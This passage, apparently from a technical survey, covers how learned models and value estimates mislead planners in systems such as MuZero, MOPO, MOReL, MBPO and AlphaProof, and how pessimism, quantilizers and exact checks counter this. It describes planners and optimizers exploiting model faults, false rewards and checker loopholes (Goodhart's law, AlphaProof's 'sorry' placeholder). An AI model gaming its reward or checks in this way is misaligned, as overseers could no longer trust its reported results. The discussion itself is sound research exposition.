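MuZero's model remained useful in searches much larger than those in its training. Schrittwieser and colleagues trained it for Go with 800 visits per move, which took about 0.1 seconds, and then allowed up to 10 seconds, or about 80,000 visits at the same speed. Its playing strength still matched that of AlphaZero, which searched with the exact rules. However, the test compared strong players in ordinary games, so it provides little evidence about unusual positions.

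The gains were much smaller on 57 Atari games. The network trained with 50 visits per move, and its average score stopped rising at about 100 visits and then fell slightly. The network already played well with a single visit, which amounts to following the policy prior. Schrittwieser and colleagues suggest the model is less accurate for Atari than for Go.

A later paper, *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning* (2020), shows that this can only be part of the explanation. Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues trained MuZero on eight tasks, including two Atari games, 9×9 Go, simulated robots and Sokoban, and switched off deep search in different parts of the program. The table gives the median score on a scale where an untrained policy scores 0 and the full program scores 100.

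| Use of deep search | Median score |
|---|---|
| None (training targets look one step ahead) | 46.7 |
| Only to compute training targets | 68.5 |
| Only to choose actions during training | 66.7 |
| For both during training | 90.3 |
| For both, and to choose actions after training | 100 |

Search added 53 points in total, and 44 of them remained when the trained program acted without search. Most of the benefit therefore came from better training targets and better data. Search after training was important mainly in Go and in the Acrobot pendulum task.

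Shallow searches were enough to produce this benefit. Hamrick and colleagues limited the tree to one, two, three or five steps during training and compared the resulting policy priors with those from unlimited trees. The limit made little difference in most tasks, and two steps gave reasonable results even in Go and Sokoban. Deeper trees helped overall in four of the eight tasks but hurt performance in Minipacman, a simple maze game based on Ms. Pac-Man. Using too many visits per move during training also lowered scores in many tasks.

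The researchers then gave the trained programs for every task except Go up to 625 visits per decision, compared with 10 to 50 in training. At 625 visits, the median score was 4.7 points below that of the normal program. They suspected that errors in the model had compounded, so they replaced the model with the exact simulator. Larger searches then improved the scores, but by a median of only about 2 points. In Ms. Pac-Man the score more than doubled, although the simulator also exposed hidden information, such as when the ghosts would become dangerous again. The exact model added so little in most tasks that model error cannot be the main reason more search stops helping. In some tasks, the prior may already choose about as well as the search can.

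Search can lower scores even with an exact model. Hamrick and colleagues trained Minipacman programs on 5, 10 or 100 mazes and tested them on new ones. With the learned model, scores rose very slightly up to 125 visits and then dropped sharply. With the exact simulator, scores improved more but began to fall at 3,125 visits, a decline they attribute to errors in the value function and the prior. Nguyen and Ramanujan found evidence of lookahead pathology in MCTS using synthetic games, whereas this decline occurred in a playable game with a trained network.

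### Search without the policy prior

Hamrick and colleagues also replaced MCTS with breadth-first search, which tries every action at one depth before going deeper. This search ignored the prior, passed the highest value up the tree instead of an average, and played the action with the highest value. Scores collapsed with any amount of search, even with the exact simulator. In Sokoban, which has five actions, evaluating each action once and playing the one with the highest value did much worse than following the prior with no search.

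The value network was trained mainly on states that the program's own policy reached, so its scores for unlikely actions were probably less accurate. The result resembles the earlier example in which a planner chose noisy options over a good one that it could value exactly. MuZero's normal search avoids much of this error because the prior gives unlikely actions few visits.

He and colleagues found a similar pattern in the learned model itself. They trained 30 MuZero programs on Cart Pole (balancing a pole), 30 on Lunar Lander (a simulated landing) and 20 on the Atari game Breakout. They then compared the rewards the model predicted for a sequence of actions with the rewards those actions earned in the real environment. Predictions for the program's own behaviour were almost exact over short sequences, but the error grew steadily as the sequences lengthened to the five or ten steps used in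 training.

The model's predictions were less accurate for unfamiliar behaviour. For each sampled state, the researchers listed every possible sequence of four actions (eight for Cart Pole) and ranked the sequences by how likely the program was to choose them. The error in predicted reward was larger for less likely sequences. They also used models from one stage of training to evaluate the program's policies from other stages, and each model was most accurate for the policy of its own stage. In Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, early models badly misjudged the later, better policies, so a deeper search in an early model would not have reliably found them. The pattern was weaker in Breakout, perhaps because the test covered only five steps.

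To isolate what the model contributes to planning, He and colleagues removed the value network from the search and estimated each leaf's value by playing random actions inside the model. They ran this search with the usual prior and with equal priors for all actions.

| Task | Learned model, equal priors | Learned model, usual prior |
|---|---|---|
| Cart Pole | Worked to some degree, far below the exact model | Better than the prior alone, but far below the exact model |
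| Lunar Lander | Failed completely | Better than the prior alone, but far below the exact model |
| Breakout | Failed completely | No better than the prior alone |

The test is harder on the model than MuZero's normal search. In Lunar Lander the plans could extend to 128 steps, although the model was trained to predict only ten, and it is least accurate on random actions. The experiment therefore shows that the model cannot support planning from scratch, but with its value network in place, MuZero still played substantially better than its prior in all three tasks.

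He and colleagues also checked directly whether the prior keeps the search where the model is reliable. In Cart Pole, after 2,000 training steps, sequences simulated with the usual prior had smaller errors in predicted value than those simulated with equal priors. The prior thus limits the planner, which explains why the same search can be safe with it and fail without it. It also makes the search less likely to find a good plan that differs greatly from past behaviour.

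Training the model to reconstruct what the program observes, as He et al. suggest, might make it reliable for more policies. This gives the network more information to learn from when data are scarce. Hamrick et al. had already added a reconstruction target to MuZero. The model became slightly more accurate, but the overall pattern of their results did not change.

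## Ensembles and pessimistic planning

MuZero's prior keeps the search near familiar behaviour, but it contains no estimate of where the model or the value function is wrong. Planners that use such an estimate usually get it from an *ensemble*, several networks trained to make the same prediction. Where the networks' predictions differ, the planner can lower the plan's score, an approach called *pessimism*.

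### Disagreement as a sign of missing data

The networks in an ensemble usually learn from the same data, but they start from different random weights and process the data in different orders. Training pushes all of them towards the results in the data, but nothing makes them agree elsewhere, so their predictions there tend to diverge.

Suppose five networks predict an object's next position as 0.9, 1.0, 1.0, 1.0 and 1.1. In a less familiar state, they predict −0.7, 0.2, 1.0, 1.9 and 2.6. The average is 1.0 in both states, but the variance is 0.005 in the first and about 1.7 in the second. A planner that used only the average would treat both predictions as equally reliable.

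In Lutter and colleagues' robot simulations, disagreement rose in states that are hard to predict, such as when a robotic finger touched the object it was spinning or a walking robot touched the floor.

### Averaging over several models

PETS, a planning algorithm from 2018, simulates each plan in several networks and averages the predicted rewards. Suppose one network in five wrongly predicts a reward of 1 for a plan and the others correctly predict 0. The average is 0.2, so the planner prefers another plan that all five correctly predict will earn 0.5. If it had used only the faulty network, it would have chosen the plan that earns 0. ME-TRPO, from the same year, trains a policy instead of searching before each action. It picks a random network for each simulated step, which makes it harder for the policy to rely on one network's mistakes.

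Averaging also weakens the optimizer's curse. If five networks make independent errors with standard deviation σ, the error of their average has a standard deviation of 0.45σ, and the expected overestimate for the highest-scoring of 1,000 equally good plans falls from 3.24σ to 1.45σ. The reduction is much smaller if the networks' errors are correlated. With a correlation of 0.5 between any two networks, averaging five reduces the overestimate only to 2.5σ, and even an unlimited number would leave 2.3σ.

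This may be why Lutter and colleagues saw little gain from using more than five networks. For models that predict a single next state, an ensemble doubled the reward in the ball-catching task and raised it by up to 20% in the others. Ensembles helped models that predict a probability distribution more. The compute needed for training and planning grows in proportion to the number of networks, and the experiments did not test whether ensembles keep their advantage when total compute is fixed.

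### Subtracting a penalty from the reward

Averaging ignores disagreement when the mean is the same. Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *MOPO*, a method for learning from fixed recordings, train a policy in the learned model with a lower reward

r − λu

where u measures the uncertainty of the transition and λ sets the size of the penalty.

Their theory requires u to be at least as large as the model's error. Suppose this error is the share of probability that the model assigns to wrong next states, and rewards lie between 0 and 1. No state is worth more than 1/(1 − γ), so an error of u can inflate a plan's value by at most γu/(1 − γ). With λ = γ/(1 − γ), the penalty cancels the largest possible inflation, and no policy scores higher in the penalised model than in the real environment. This penalty is very strict, because at γ = 0.99, λ is 99, and an error of 1% lowers the reward by 0.99,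 almost the highest reward for a step. In practice, Yu and colleagues therefore choose λ by trial.

A penalty can help even if its size is only roughly right, because it removes some of the advantage that the optimizer's curse gives uncertain plans. In the earlier example, one option was worth exactly 1 and several others were worth 0, with a noise of 1 in their scores. The table shows the effect of subtracting a fixed penalty from each noisy score. The last column covers a different case, with a single noisy option truly worth 1.5.

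| Penalty | Wrong choice, 5 noisy options worth 0 | Wrong choice, 20 noisy options worth 0 | Planner takes a noisy option worth 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 58% | 97% | 69% |
| 1 | 11% | 37% | 31% |
| 2 | 0.7% | 3% | 7% |

A penalty of 1 prevents most of the wrong choices among five options, even though it is too small to cover many of the errors. It also makes the planner miss more of the good uncertain options. As with shrinkage, the penalty would not change the choice if all the options were equally uncertain.

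### What the penalty achieved

In MOPO's practical version, each network predicts a normal distribution over next states, and u is the largest standard deviation any of them predicts. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that this has no theoretical guarantee. They compared this penalty with others on four simulated robot tasks. In two of them, the robot had to do something the recordings did not show. A cheetah-like robot had to jump, although the recordings contained only running, and a four-legged "ant" had to run at a 30-degree angle instead of straight ahead. The table gives average total rewards.

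| Penalty | Cheetah, running | Walker, walking | Cheetah, jumping | Ant, at an angle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted spread (MOPO) | 6,406 | 1,916 | 4,017 | 2,531 |
| Disagreement between networks | 6,449 | 1,924 | 3,577 | 2,256 |
| True error of the model | 6,984 | not tested | 3,819 | not tested |
| None | 6,409 | 1,421 | −981 | 19 |

The penalty made no difference to the running cheetah, but it made a large difference when the robot had to leave the recorded behaviour. The best recorded episodes would have scored 1,809 for jumping and 2,312 for the ant, so MOPO did better than its data on both tasks. The ant result is more reliable, because the jumping scores without a penalty had a standard deviation of 5,625, and the program MOPO builds on, which also has no penalty, averaged 2,971 for jumping. On that task, the rough penalty worked as well as one based on the model's true error,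 which is unknown outside a simulator.

MOPO had limited ability to generalize beyond its training data. The ant also learned to run at 45 degrees, scoring almost as much as the best recorded episode, but failed at 60 and 90 degrees.

The penalty could not make up for a poor model either. One benchmark dataset for a one-legged robot included expert behaviour. On a scale where random play scores 0 and an expert scores 100, simply imitating the recordings scored 112, the program without a penalty scored 56 and MOPO scored 24. *MOPO* suggests that recordings with little variety make it harder to learn a model that generalises. *Reinforcement Learning based control of Cancer Chemotherapy treatments* (2026) notes that MOPO often fails to reach expert level when its data contain expert behaviour.

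### Ending the simulation in a bad state

*MOReL* (Kidambi, Netrapalli and colleagues, 2020) divides state-action pairs into known and unknown. When a simulated plan reaches an unknown pair, the model moves it permanently to an extra state called HALT, which gives a negative reward at every step. If real rewards lie between −1 and 1, HALT gives −1 per step. At γ = 0.99, the discounted total is −100, the lowest value any real state could have.

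In practice, the method uses an ensemble to find unknown combinations. According to *A Survey on Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2023), the method measures, for each pair of networks, the average distance between the next states they predict. If the largest of these distances exceeds a threshold, the combination counts as unknown.

Kidambi and colleagues prove that a policy's score in this model can exceed its real value only because of errors about the starting states or in the known region. But the score can be much too low if the policy soon enters the unknown region. With the same rewards and discount, the bound on this underestimate is 200 × 0.99ᵀ, where T is the step at which the policy first leaves the known region. The bound is 73 for T = 100 and 1.3 for T = 500.

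If the only route to a large reward passes through one uncertain transition, MOPO subtracts a penalty for that step and may still accept the route, whereas MOReL rejects it however large the reward is. Yu and colleagues see this as an advantage of MOPO, because a policy can take a few risky actions and return to familiar states. But MOReL is safer if the reward is a model error, because it never counts rewards predicted beyond an unknown transition. In its own paper's tests, MOReL had the best results in 12 of 20 combinations of task and dataset, compared with 5 for the best earlier method.

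### The lower of two value estimates

Value functions can use the same idea. TD3, a 2018 algorithm for continuous actions such as motor forces, trains two value networks and uses the lower estimate in the training target:

r + γ min(Q₁(s′, a′), Q₂(s′, a′))

*Clipped double Q-learning* uses the smaller of two value estimates in the target. In ordinary double Q-learning, if the estimate that scores the chosen action is too high, the full error enters the target. With clipping, an overestimate enters only if the other estimate is also too high.

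If both estimates have independent normal errors with standard deviation σ, and those errors did not influence the choice of action, the lower one is too low by 0.56σ on average. The upward bias from choosing the best-looking action partly offsets this. Suppose Q₁ selects the action from n equally good ones. Since the lower and the higher of two numbers add up to their sum, the average error of the lower estimate is

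(expected maximum of n errors) − (expected maximum of n + 1 errors)

In this idealised case, the target's average error is −0.28σ for two actions and −0.05σ for ten. It is always negative, so the target is too low on average.

Underestimation can also build up over repeated training. A bias of −0.56σ per backup would level off at −55σ for γ = 0.99, under the same extreme assumptions that gave a bias of 81 for Q-learning. Underestimation is usually less harmful than overestimation because a policy that seeks high values avoids underrated actions, though this can make it miss good ones.

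The two networks learn from the same data and targets, so their errors are probably correlated. With ten equally good actions and a correlation of 0.5 between the two errors for each action, the lower estimate is too high by about 0.7σ. This could partly explain why Lin and colleagues found severe overestimation in TD-MPC2, which already uses the lower of two estimates.

### A guarantee for learning from fixed data

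Jin, Yang and Wang (2020), in *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?*, prove that pessimism limits the damage from gaps in a fixed dataset. Their algorithm works backwards from the last step of the task. At each step it estimates each action's value from the data, subtracts a penalty Γ, and chooses the action with the highest result.

For a single decision, suppose that each penalty is at least as large as the error in the corresponding score. The true value of the chosen option is then at least its penalised score. Because the chosen option has the highest penalised score, that score is at least the penalised score of the best option, which is below the best option's true value by at most twice its penalty. The loss is therefore at most twice the penalty on the best option, however large the other penalties are.

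For example, suppose the best of 51 actions is worth 0.5 and appears 400 times in the data, while each of the others is worth 0 and appears once. Each observed reward includes random noise with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the 50 single observations averages about 2.2, so a planner that picks the action with the highest average reward almost always chooses wrongly. A pessimistic planner instead subtracts 3/√n from each average, where n is the number of observations. The penalty is 0.15 for the best action and 3 for each of the others. There is about an 87% chance that all 51 errors are smaller than their penalties. In that case the planner loses at most 0.3, so it must choose the best action, because any other would lose 0.5. The actual chance of a correct choice is about 98%.

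In a task with several steps, the loss is at most twice the sum of the penalties that the best policy would incur. A dataset can therefore leave most of the environment unexplored without harming the result, as long as it covers the states and actions the best policy would encounter. If it doesn't cover them, no algorithm can fully make up for the missing data. Jin and colleagues show that no method can have a much better worst-case loss when rewards and transitions depend linearly on known features.

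The guarantee requires data from the environment in which the policy will act, though any strategy may have collected them. It also requires that, with high probability, the penalty be at least as large as the estimation error for every state, action and step at once. If there are few states and actions, a program can count observations. *Towards Instance-Optimal Offline Reinforcement Learning with Pessimism* (2021) gives a penalty that shrinks with the square root of the count, so four times as many observations halve it. No such formula exists for a neural network's error on an unfamiliar state, and a penalty based on an ensemble only estimates that error.

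### When all the networks are wrong

Networks trained on the same data can make the same false prediction. Suppose the recordings of a maze never show an agent walking into a certain wall. All five networks may have learned from open corridors that a step to the right moves the agent one square to the right, so they all predict that it passes through the wall. Their disagreement and the penalty are then both zero, and adding more networks of the same kind would not help.

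The planner's search makes this worse. With the reward r − λu, underestimating u raises a plan's score, just as overestimating r does. A planner that compares thousands of plans therefore also tends to select plans whose uncertainty is underestimated, another instance of the optimizer's curse.

Lutter and colleagues' planner only averaged its networks' predicted rewards, and it planned to move the ball through the bottom of the cup. This is strong evidence against relying on averaging, but it does not show whether a penalty for disagreement would have ruled out these plans. That depends on whether the networks disagreed about the collision.

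### Caution and exploration

A planner that avoids uncertain states never collects the data that would make them certain. This matters little when the data are fixed, but it slows learning in a program that can keep collecting data. Exploration methods often add a bonus for uncertainty instead. Jin and colleagues point out that their penalty is such a bonus with the sign reversed.

*COPlanner* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2023) uses the ensemble's uncertainty as a penalty in simulation and as a bonus in the real environment. Before each step, the policy proposes several actions. The program simulates each of them several steps ahead and separately totals the predicted rewards and the variance between the networks' predictions. When it generates simulated data to train the policy, it subtracts the variance, which keeps the simulation where the model is reliable. When it acts in the real environment,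 it adds the variance, so it tries uncertain actions that also promise a high reward, and the real results then correct the model. An overrated plan thus loses some real reward once, while training on simulated data could repeat the error many times.

The method's average scores were higher than those of other model-based programs by 16.9% on one set of simulated control tasks, 32.8% on another and 9.6% on tasks with camera images. It suits simulators better than real machines, where trying an uncertain action could cause damage.

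### Penalties inside the planner

Researchers have also put the penalty into planners that search before every action. Spieler and Behnke train several value networks and, for each state in a simulated plan, multiply the average of their estimates by the standard deviation. The planner subtracts 1% of this product from the plan's score. Multiplying by the average adapts the penalty to the scale of each task's rewards, but this works only when the average is positive. If the average were −10 and the standard deviation 2, the product would be −20, and subtracting 1% of it would raise the plan's score.

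The penalty was tested with already trained models from BMPC, whose policy imitates its planner. The table gives averages over three training runs.

| Task | With penalty | Without penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Swinging up a two-link pendulum | 596 | 583 |
| Running humanoid | 531 | 524 |
| Humanoid reaching for a target | 4,348 | 4,239 |
| Robot arm pressing a button (success rate) | 67% | 100% |

The first three differences are smaller than the variation between runs, and in the fourth the planner without a penalty did better. Spieler and Behnke attribute the small benefit to BMPC's fairly accurate value estimates. If they are right, TD-MPC2 should benefit more, because its estimates are worse, but adding the penalty to its own planner lowered the scores in all three groups of tasks. Spieler and Behnke found the penalty more useful when the program also planned with it during training, so that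 it affected which data the program collected.

*Uncertainty-Aware Robotic World Model Makes Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Work* (2025) applies MOPO's penalty to a model learned from recordings of robots. The resulting policy can cautiously go beyond the recorded behaviour, and the training algorithm also limits how much the policy changes at each update. Boyalakuntla and colleagues' program penalizes uncertain final states but also changes the training targets, so its gains on difficult humanoid tasks cannot be credited to the penalty alone.

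In tree search, the effect of a penalty depends on how the search combines its scores. If every leaf score is at or below the true value, minimax never overrates a move, because taking maxima and minima of underestimates cannot produce an overestimate. MCTS can still overrate a move, because its averages include weak replies. In the small tree at the beginning, MCTS scored move A at 0.64 instead of 0.60 after nine visits, using only exact scores. Subtracting 0.02 from each score would still leave A overrated at 0.62.

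## Limiting the planner, adding data and checking outcomes

An uncertainty penalty fails when all the networks in an ensemble make the same mistake. Several remedies do not need an uncertainty estimate, such as keeping the planner close to behaviour that the data cover, collecting real data in the states the planner visits, or replacing the learned score with an exact check.

### Short simulations from real states

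MBPO, a program for controlling simulated robots, limits how many steps it simulates with its learned model (Janner, Fu and colleagues, *When to Trust Your Model*, 2019). It stores every real state the robot has visited, picks one at random and simulates the current policy from there for k steps. It does this many times and trains the policy on the results. Errors can compound for only k steps, however long the task is. According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), such programs often have 5 to 20 simulated transitions for every real one.

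Janner and colleagues also derive a limit on how much the simulated return can exceed the real one. Let ε be the largest share of probability that the current policy moves to different actions, compared with the policy that collected the data. Let δ be the model's error under the current policy, and R the highest reward per step. Two of the paper's three terms combine, and the limit becomes

2R × [γᵏε / (1 − γ)² + kδ / (1 − γ)]

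The first part is the loss from starting in states that an older policy chose, and the second is the loss from the model's errors. One more step of simulation reduces the first part by γᵏε/(1 − γ) and adds δ/(1 − γ) to the second, so it helps as long as γᵏε is greater than δ. With γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.1, the best simulation length is 11 steps for δ = 0.09 and 69 steps for δ = 0.05. If δ is larger than ε, it is best not to use the model.

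These lengths are only a rough guide. With rewards of at most 1, the limit in both cases is well over 1,000, although no policy can earn more than 100. A program also cannot measure δ directly, because its data come from the older policy. Janner and colleagues' more cautious version of the limit assumes that δ grows by 2ε when the policy changes, which makes the best length always zero. In their measurements, the error grew more slowly than that, especially for models trained on more data.

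On some tasks, MBPO learned about ten times faster than earlier programs that didn't use a model. On a four-legged "ant" robot, it scored as high after 300,000 real steps as SAC, the algorithm that trains its policy, did on its own after 3 million. On a one-legged robot, lengthening the simulations from 1 to 15 steps during training gave the best results, but a constant length of one step kept much of the benefit. Simulations of 200 steps worked less well, although the model was still fairly accurate at that length, and simulations of 500 steps were too inaccurate for learning. *Trust the Model Where It Trusts Itself* (2024) adapts the length of each simulation to how reliable the model is in the region being simulated.

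Short simulations rely on the learned value function for everything beyond their last step. A program that simulates one step is barely affected by the model's errors but fully affected by the overestimation that bootstrapping causes. The simulations also start only from states the robot has already reached, so a very different strategy can emerge only gradually.

### Search that stays near its prior

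In AlphaZero, the policy prior limits the search. *Monte-Carlo tree search as regularized policy optimization* shows that the visit shares approximately solve a known optimisation problem. They maximise the average of Q(a), minus λ times the KL divergence between the prior and the visit shares, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ. The exact solution gives action a the share

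λP(a) / (α − Q(a)), with λ = c√N / (b + N)

where b is the number of actions, N is the number of visits, and α is the number that makes the shares add up to 1. The actual shares differ from the solution by at most (b − 1)/(b + N) if the solution stays constant during the search. For 35 moves and 800 visits, that is four percentage points.

The weight λ shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√N, so the prior constrains a long search less than a short one. Suppose a bad move has a prior of 0.1 and the value network overrates it at 0.8, while the only other move has a prior of 0.9 and a correct value of 0.6. With c = 1, the solution gives the bad move 59% of the visits after 100 visits, 84% after 800 and 96% after 10,000, although the actual search lags somewhat behind. If λ stayed at its 100-visit level, the share would remain at 59% however long the search ran. This would limit the damage from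 an overrated move but also stop the search from fully correcting a wrong prior.

The paper uses the result to improve AlphaZero. Its variant acts, searches and trains with the exact solution instead of the visit counts. The variant did better than AlphaZero on Atari games and continuous control tasks. It helped most when the search ran few simulations, because a few visits cannot represent the shares precisely and a newly found good move needs many more visits before its share reflects its value. These gains come from using the search's values more efficiently, so they are not evidence that the variant protects against wrong values.

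### Choosing at random among the best

A *quantilizer* limits the planner more strictly. Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety nonprofit, proposed it as an alternative to choosing the highest-scoring action. It takes a base distribution, such as the actions people usually take, ranks the actions by score, and draws at random from the top fraction q of the distribution. A planner could approximate this with q = 0.1 by drawing 1,000 plans from its policy prior and choosing one at random from the 100 highest-scoring.

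An action with probability p(a) in the base distribution then has a probability of at most p(a)/q. For any cost c(a) that is never negative, the expected cost is therefore at most

(1/q) × Σ p(a)c(a)

or 1/q times the expected cost of the base distribution. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) gives the examples of a factor of 10 for the top 10% and 100 for the top 1%. This holds for every such cost, so the program does not need to know which actions are harmful.

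In a hypothetical example, one plan in 1,000 exploits a fault in the model. These plans get the highest scores but have a true value of −10. The scores of all other plans are correct and normally distributed, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1.

| Fraction q | Chance of a faulty plan | Average true value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no selection) | 0.1% | −0.01 |
| 0.5 | 0.2% | 0.78 |
| 0.1 | 1% | 1.64 |
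| 0.01 | 10% | 1.43 |
| 0.001 | 100% | −10 |

A planner that took the best of 10,000 plans would almost certainly choose a faulty one. With a perfect model, the same planner would earn about 3.85, more than twice the best value in the table. Limiting the planner protects against faults but gives up this potential gain. Choosing q well requires some idea of how common the faults are, because the average value falls again once q is too small.

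*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) applies the idea to an agent whose observed rewards are sometimes false. The agent visits every state, then picks one at random from those with an observed reward of at least δ and stays there. If 1% of the states have false rewards, the paper's formula sets δ at 0.9. If the true rewards are spread evenly between 0 and 1, about 10% of the states have a true reward of at least 0.9, and states with false rewards add at most another 1%. The agent therefore ends up in a state with a false reward at most about 9% of the time. An agent that chose the state with the highest observed reward could end up in one every time.

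MIRI lists two weaknesses of quantilizing. One arises when the program makes repeated decisions. With q = 0.1, the expected harm from a single quantilized choice is at most 10 times that of the base distribution. If the program quantilizes ten choices separately and harm depends on a particular combination of them, the limit grows to 10¹⁰ times. If the harms from the separate decisions add up instead, the limit stays at 10 times. Quantilizing the whole plan at once avoids the growth, but then the program cannot replan along the way.

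The other weakness appears when ordinary actions tend to be either very good or very bad. The base distribution's expected harm is then already high, and a quantilizer can multiply it without multiplying the benefits that balanced it. LessWrong's *Quantilization*, a reference page last edited in 2024, describes the quantilizer as more of a theoretical tool than a design that could be built.

### Real data where the planner goes

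A program can also use the planner's mistakes to improve the model. It carries out the plan, records what happens, retrains the model on the enlarged dataset and plans again. Researchers call this *data aggregation*. It suits errors that make bad actions look good to the planner, because carrying out those actions produces data where the model is wrong.

Suppose the real route through a maze takes seven steps, and the model contains false openings that create routes of three, four and five steps. Retraining after each failed attempt removes one false opening, so the planner takes the real route after three failures. In general, a plan whose predicted value is at least that of the best real plan either earns what the model predicted or produces data that contradict the model.

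Errors in the opposite direction can remain, as with underrated positions in self-play. For example, the model may have a wall where the maze has a real shortcut. Retraining can also fail to remove an error. A single new transition among thousands hardly affects the average prediction error, so a network may keep predicting the false opening unless the training gives the new data enough weight.

MBPO uses this loop, and Janner and colleagues checked whether its policy exploited the model. On the one-legged robot, returns in the model and in the real environment were highly correlated. On other tasks, the model tended to underestimate the real return. They attribute the apparent lack of exploitation to the short simulations, but the fresh data may also have contributed. MOPO also uses short simulations but learns from fixed recordings, and without its uncertainty penalty its ant robot received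 almost no reward. The tasks differ, so the comparison only suggests that short simulations are not enough on their own to prevent exploitation.

Data are hard to collect on physical robots. *How to Train Your Robot with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ibarz, Tan and colleagues, 2020) reviews a system in which robots recorded their own attempts to move hundreds of objects. The program used these recordings to learn a model that predicted future camera images, then planned with it. The same model was used for many tasks, from putting an apple on a plate to folding shorts. Despite the broad data, the planner still exploited errors in the model and the reward function, and performance was inconsistent. The robots could collect data unattended only because they worked over bins whose sloping edges kept the objects from falling out.

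Some data are too dangerous to collect, and Bhamidipaty and colleagues give near-accidents in driving as an example. A program that would have to crash to learn that a manoeuvre causes a crash needs another source of correction, such as the human preferences they propose.

### Replanning after every step

Replanning prevents small errors from accumulating in the robot's actual position. In the earlier example of a falling pole, an error of 0.01 per step grew to as much as 11.6 after 50 steps. If the planner observes the real state after each step and plans again from there, its prediction of the next state is off by at most 0.01. The rest of each plan can still be wrong, but the robot does not carry it out.

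Replanning without retraining does not remove a false reward that attracts the planner. An agent in front of an opening that exists only in its learned model will plan to walk through it, fail to move, and make the same plan again. Lutter and colleagues' planner regularly tried to push the ball through the bottom of the cup, even though it replanned as it went. Replanning also comes too late if a single action does lasting damage, and it requires a search at every step instead of once per task.

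### Exact checks in place of learned scores

For some tasks, a program can check a result exactly. In chess, endgame tablebases list the true result of every position with only a few pieces left. A search that reaches such a position can use the table instead of its evaluator, so the score of that leaf has no error. The result of a finished self-play game is a weaker check, because the players may not have tried a better reply.

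A mathematical proof covers every case. Lean is a *proof assistant*, a program in which a person or another program builds a proof from small commands called *tactics*. Each tactic changes the list of statements left to prove. A small core program, the *kernel*, then checks the entire proof.

*Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system that applies an AlphaZero-style search to Lean. A network with 3 billion parameters suggests tactics and estimates how many more the proof will need. Lean carries out the tactics, so the transitions are exact. When a tactic splits the problem into several parts, the search has to prove all of them, and the position takes the value of the part with the longest proof.

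Only the suggestions and the value are learned, and the final check uses neither. If the value network overrates a position from which no proof exists, the search wastes time there, and if it underrates the right position, the search may reach it late or never. Neither error can make the search certify a false theorem, because the search reports success only when the kernel accepts a complete proof.

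In MuZero's Minipacman tests, larger searches lowered the score because they changed which action the program chose. But a proof remains valid once found, so extending the same search can solve more problems but not fewer. The table gives the share of problems that AlphaProof solved. A TPU is Google's chip for neural networks.

| Computing time per problem | School competitions (miniF2F) | Past International Mathematical Olympiads, without geometry | University competition (Putnam) |
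|---|---|---|---|
| 2 TPU minutes | 96.3% | 33.2% | 27.9% |
| 12 TPU hours | 97.7% | 43.7% | 39.4% |
| 50 TPU days, with extra training | 97.5% | 53.9% | 45.5% |
| 500 TPU days, with extra training | 99.6% | 58.3% | 56.1% |

The top two rows differ only in the amount of search, and searching 360 times as much added 10 to 12 points on the harder sets. In the other rows, the program also generated variants of the problem, tried to prove them and trained its network on the results that Lean verified. This method combines an exact check with new data close to the problem, and it solved many problems that search alone had not.

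A bad network can still waste so much search time that the program never finds a proof in any practical amount of time. The fully trained AlphaProof solved about 30% of the Olympiad problems with only 300 simulations, which earlier versions could not match even with vastly more search. At the 2024 Olympiad, AlphaProof proved three of the five non-geometry problems, with two to three days of computation for each, and failed on both combinatorics problems.

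The exact check also helped when AlphaProof had to find an answer before proving it. A language model produced hundreds of candidates, and AlphaProof quickly refuted the vast majority. A learned plausibility score might have favoured a convincing wrong answer.

Several newer systems use the same design. *Aristotle* (2025) searches with a learned value function over Lean positions. The open system *NanoProof* (2026) follows AlphaProof's search closely and discards tactics as soon as Lean rejects them. *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* (2026) notes that training rewards in this field typically just signal that a proof is complete.

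The search will also exploit any loophole in the check itself. Lean has a placeholder, "sorry", for missing proofs, and AlphaProof rejects any tactic whose result contains it. AlphaProof's software uses a similar placeholder internally to work on one part of a problem at a time. Hubert and colleagues restricted access to this placeholder, and Lean's kernel still has to accept the finished proof.

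Exact checking also requires an accurate formal statement of the problem. A language model translated about a million problems into Lean for training, where a mistranslated problem did no harm because it was still a valid exercise. For the Olympiad, experts translated the problems by hand, because Lean's kernel checks only whether a proof is valid for the formal statement, which would not reveal a mistranslation.

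## Search against learned reward models and other proxy objectives

Lean's kernel cannot detect a mistranslated problem, so a program could find a valid proof of the wrong theorem. A similar mismatch arises whenever a program optimises a *proxy objective*, a measurable quantity that stands in for the one its designers want. In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once someone uses it for control. *Goodhart's law* is better known in a later wording: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways in which this happens.

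| Form | What goes wrong | Example | Closest mechanism in planning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regressional | The proxy is the goal plus noise | Drafting basketball players by height alone | The optimizer's curse |
| Extremal | Optimisation reaches cases in which proxy and goal no longer go together | Answers far longer than any in the training data | Model exploitation, overrated unfamiliar actions |
| Causal | Proxy and goal have a common cause, so raising the proxy alone does nothing for the goal | Padding an answer because informative answers tend to be long | None |
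| Adversarial | An agent actively manipulates the proxy | A program trained to find KataGo's blind spots | Attacks on a game program |

The basketball example comes from *Embedded Agency* (2019), which calls the regressional form the easiest to beat because Bayesian shrinkage corrects it. If the goal and the noise are independent and normal, shrinkage lowers high scores without changing their order, so a higher score still means a better option on average. Regressional errors of this kind therefore cannot explain cases where more optimisation makes the result worse. Extremal errors can explain such cases, because they appear only after the search leaves the range in which the proxy was reliable.

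### Reward that rises and then falls

Chatbot developers use a proxy of this kind called a *reward model*. It is a network trained to predict which of two answers people will prefer, using choices people have made between pairs of answers. Developers can optimise against the reward model with *best-of-n sampling*, in which the chatbot writes n answers and only the one with the highest predicted reward is kept. They can also use reinforcement learning to train the chatbot to write answers with high predicted reward more often.

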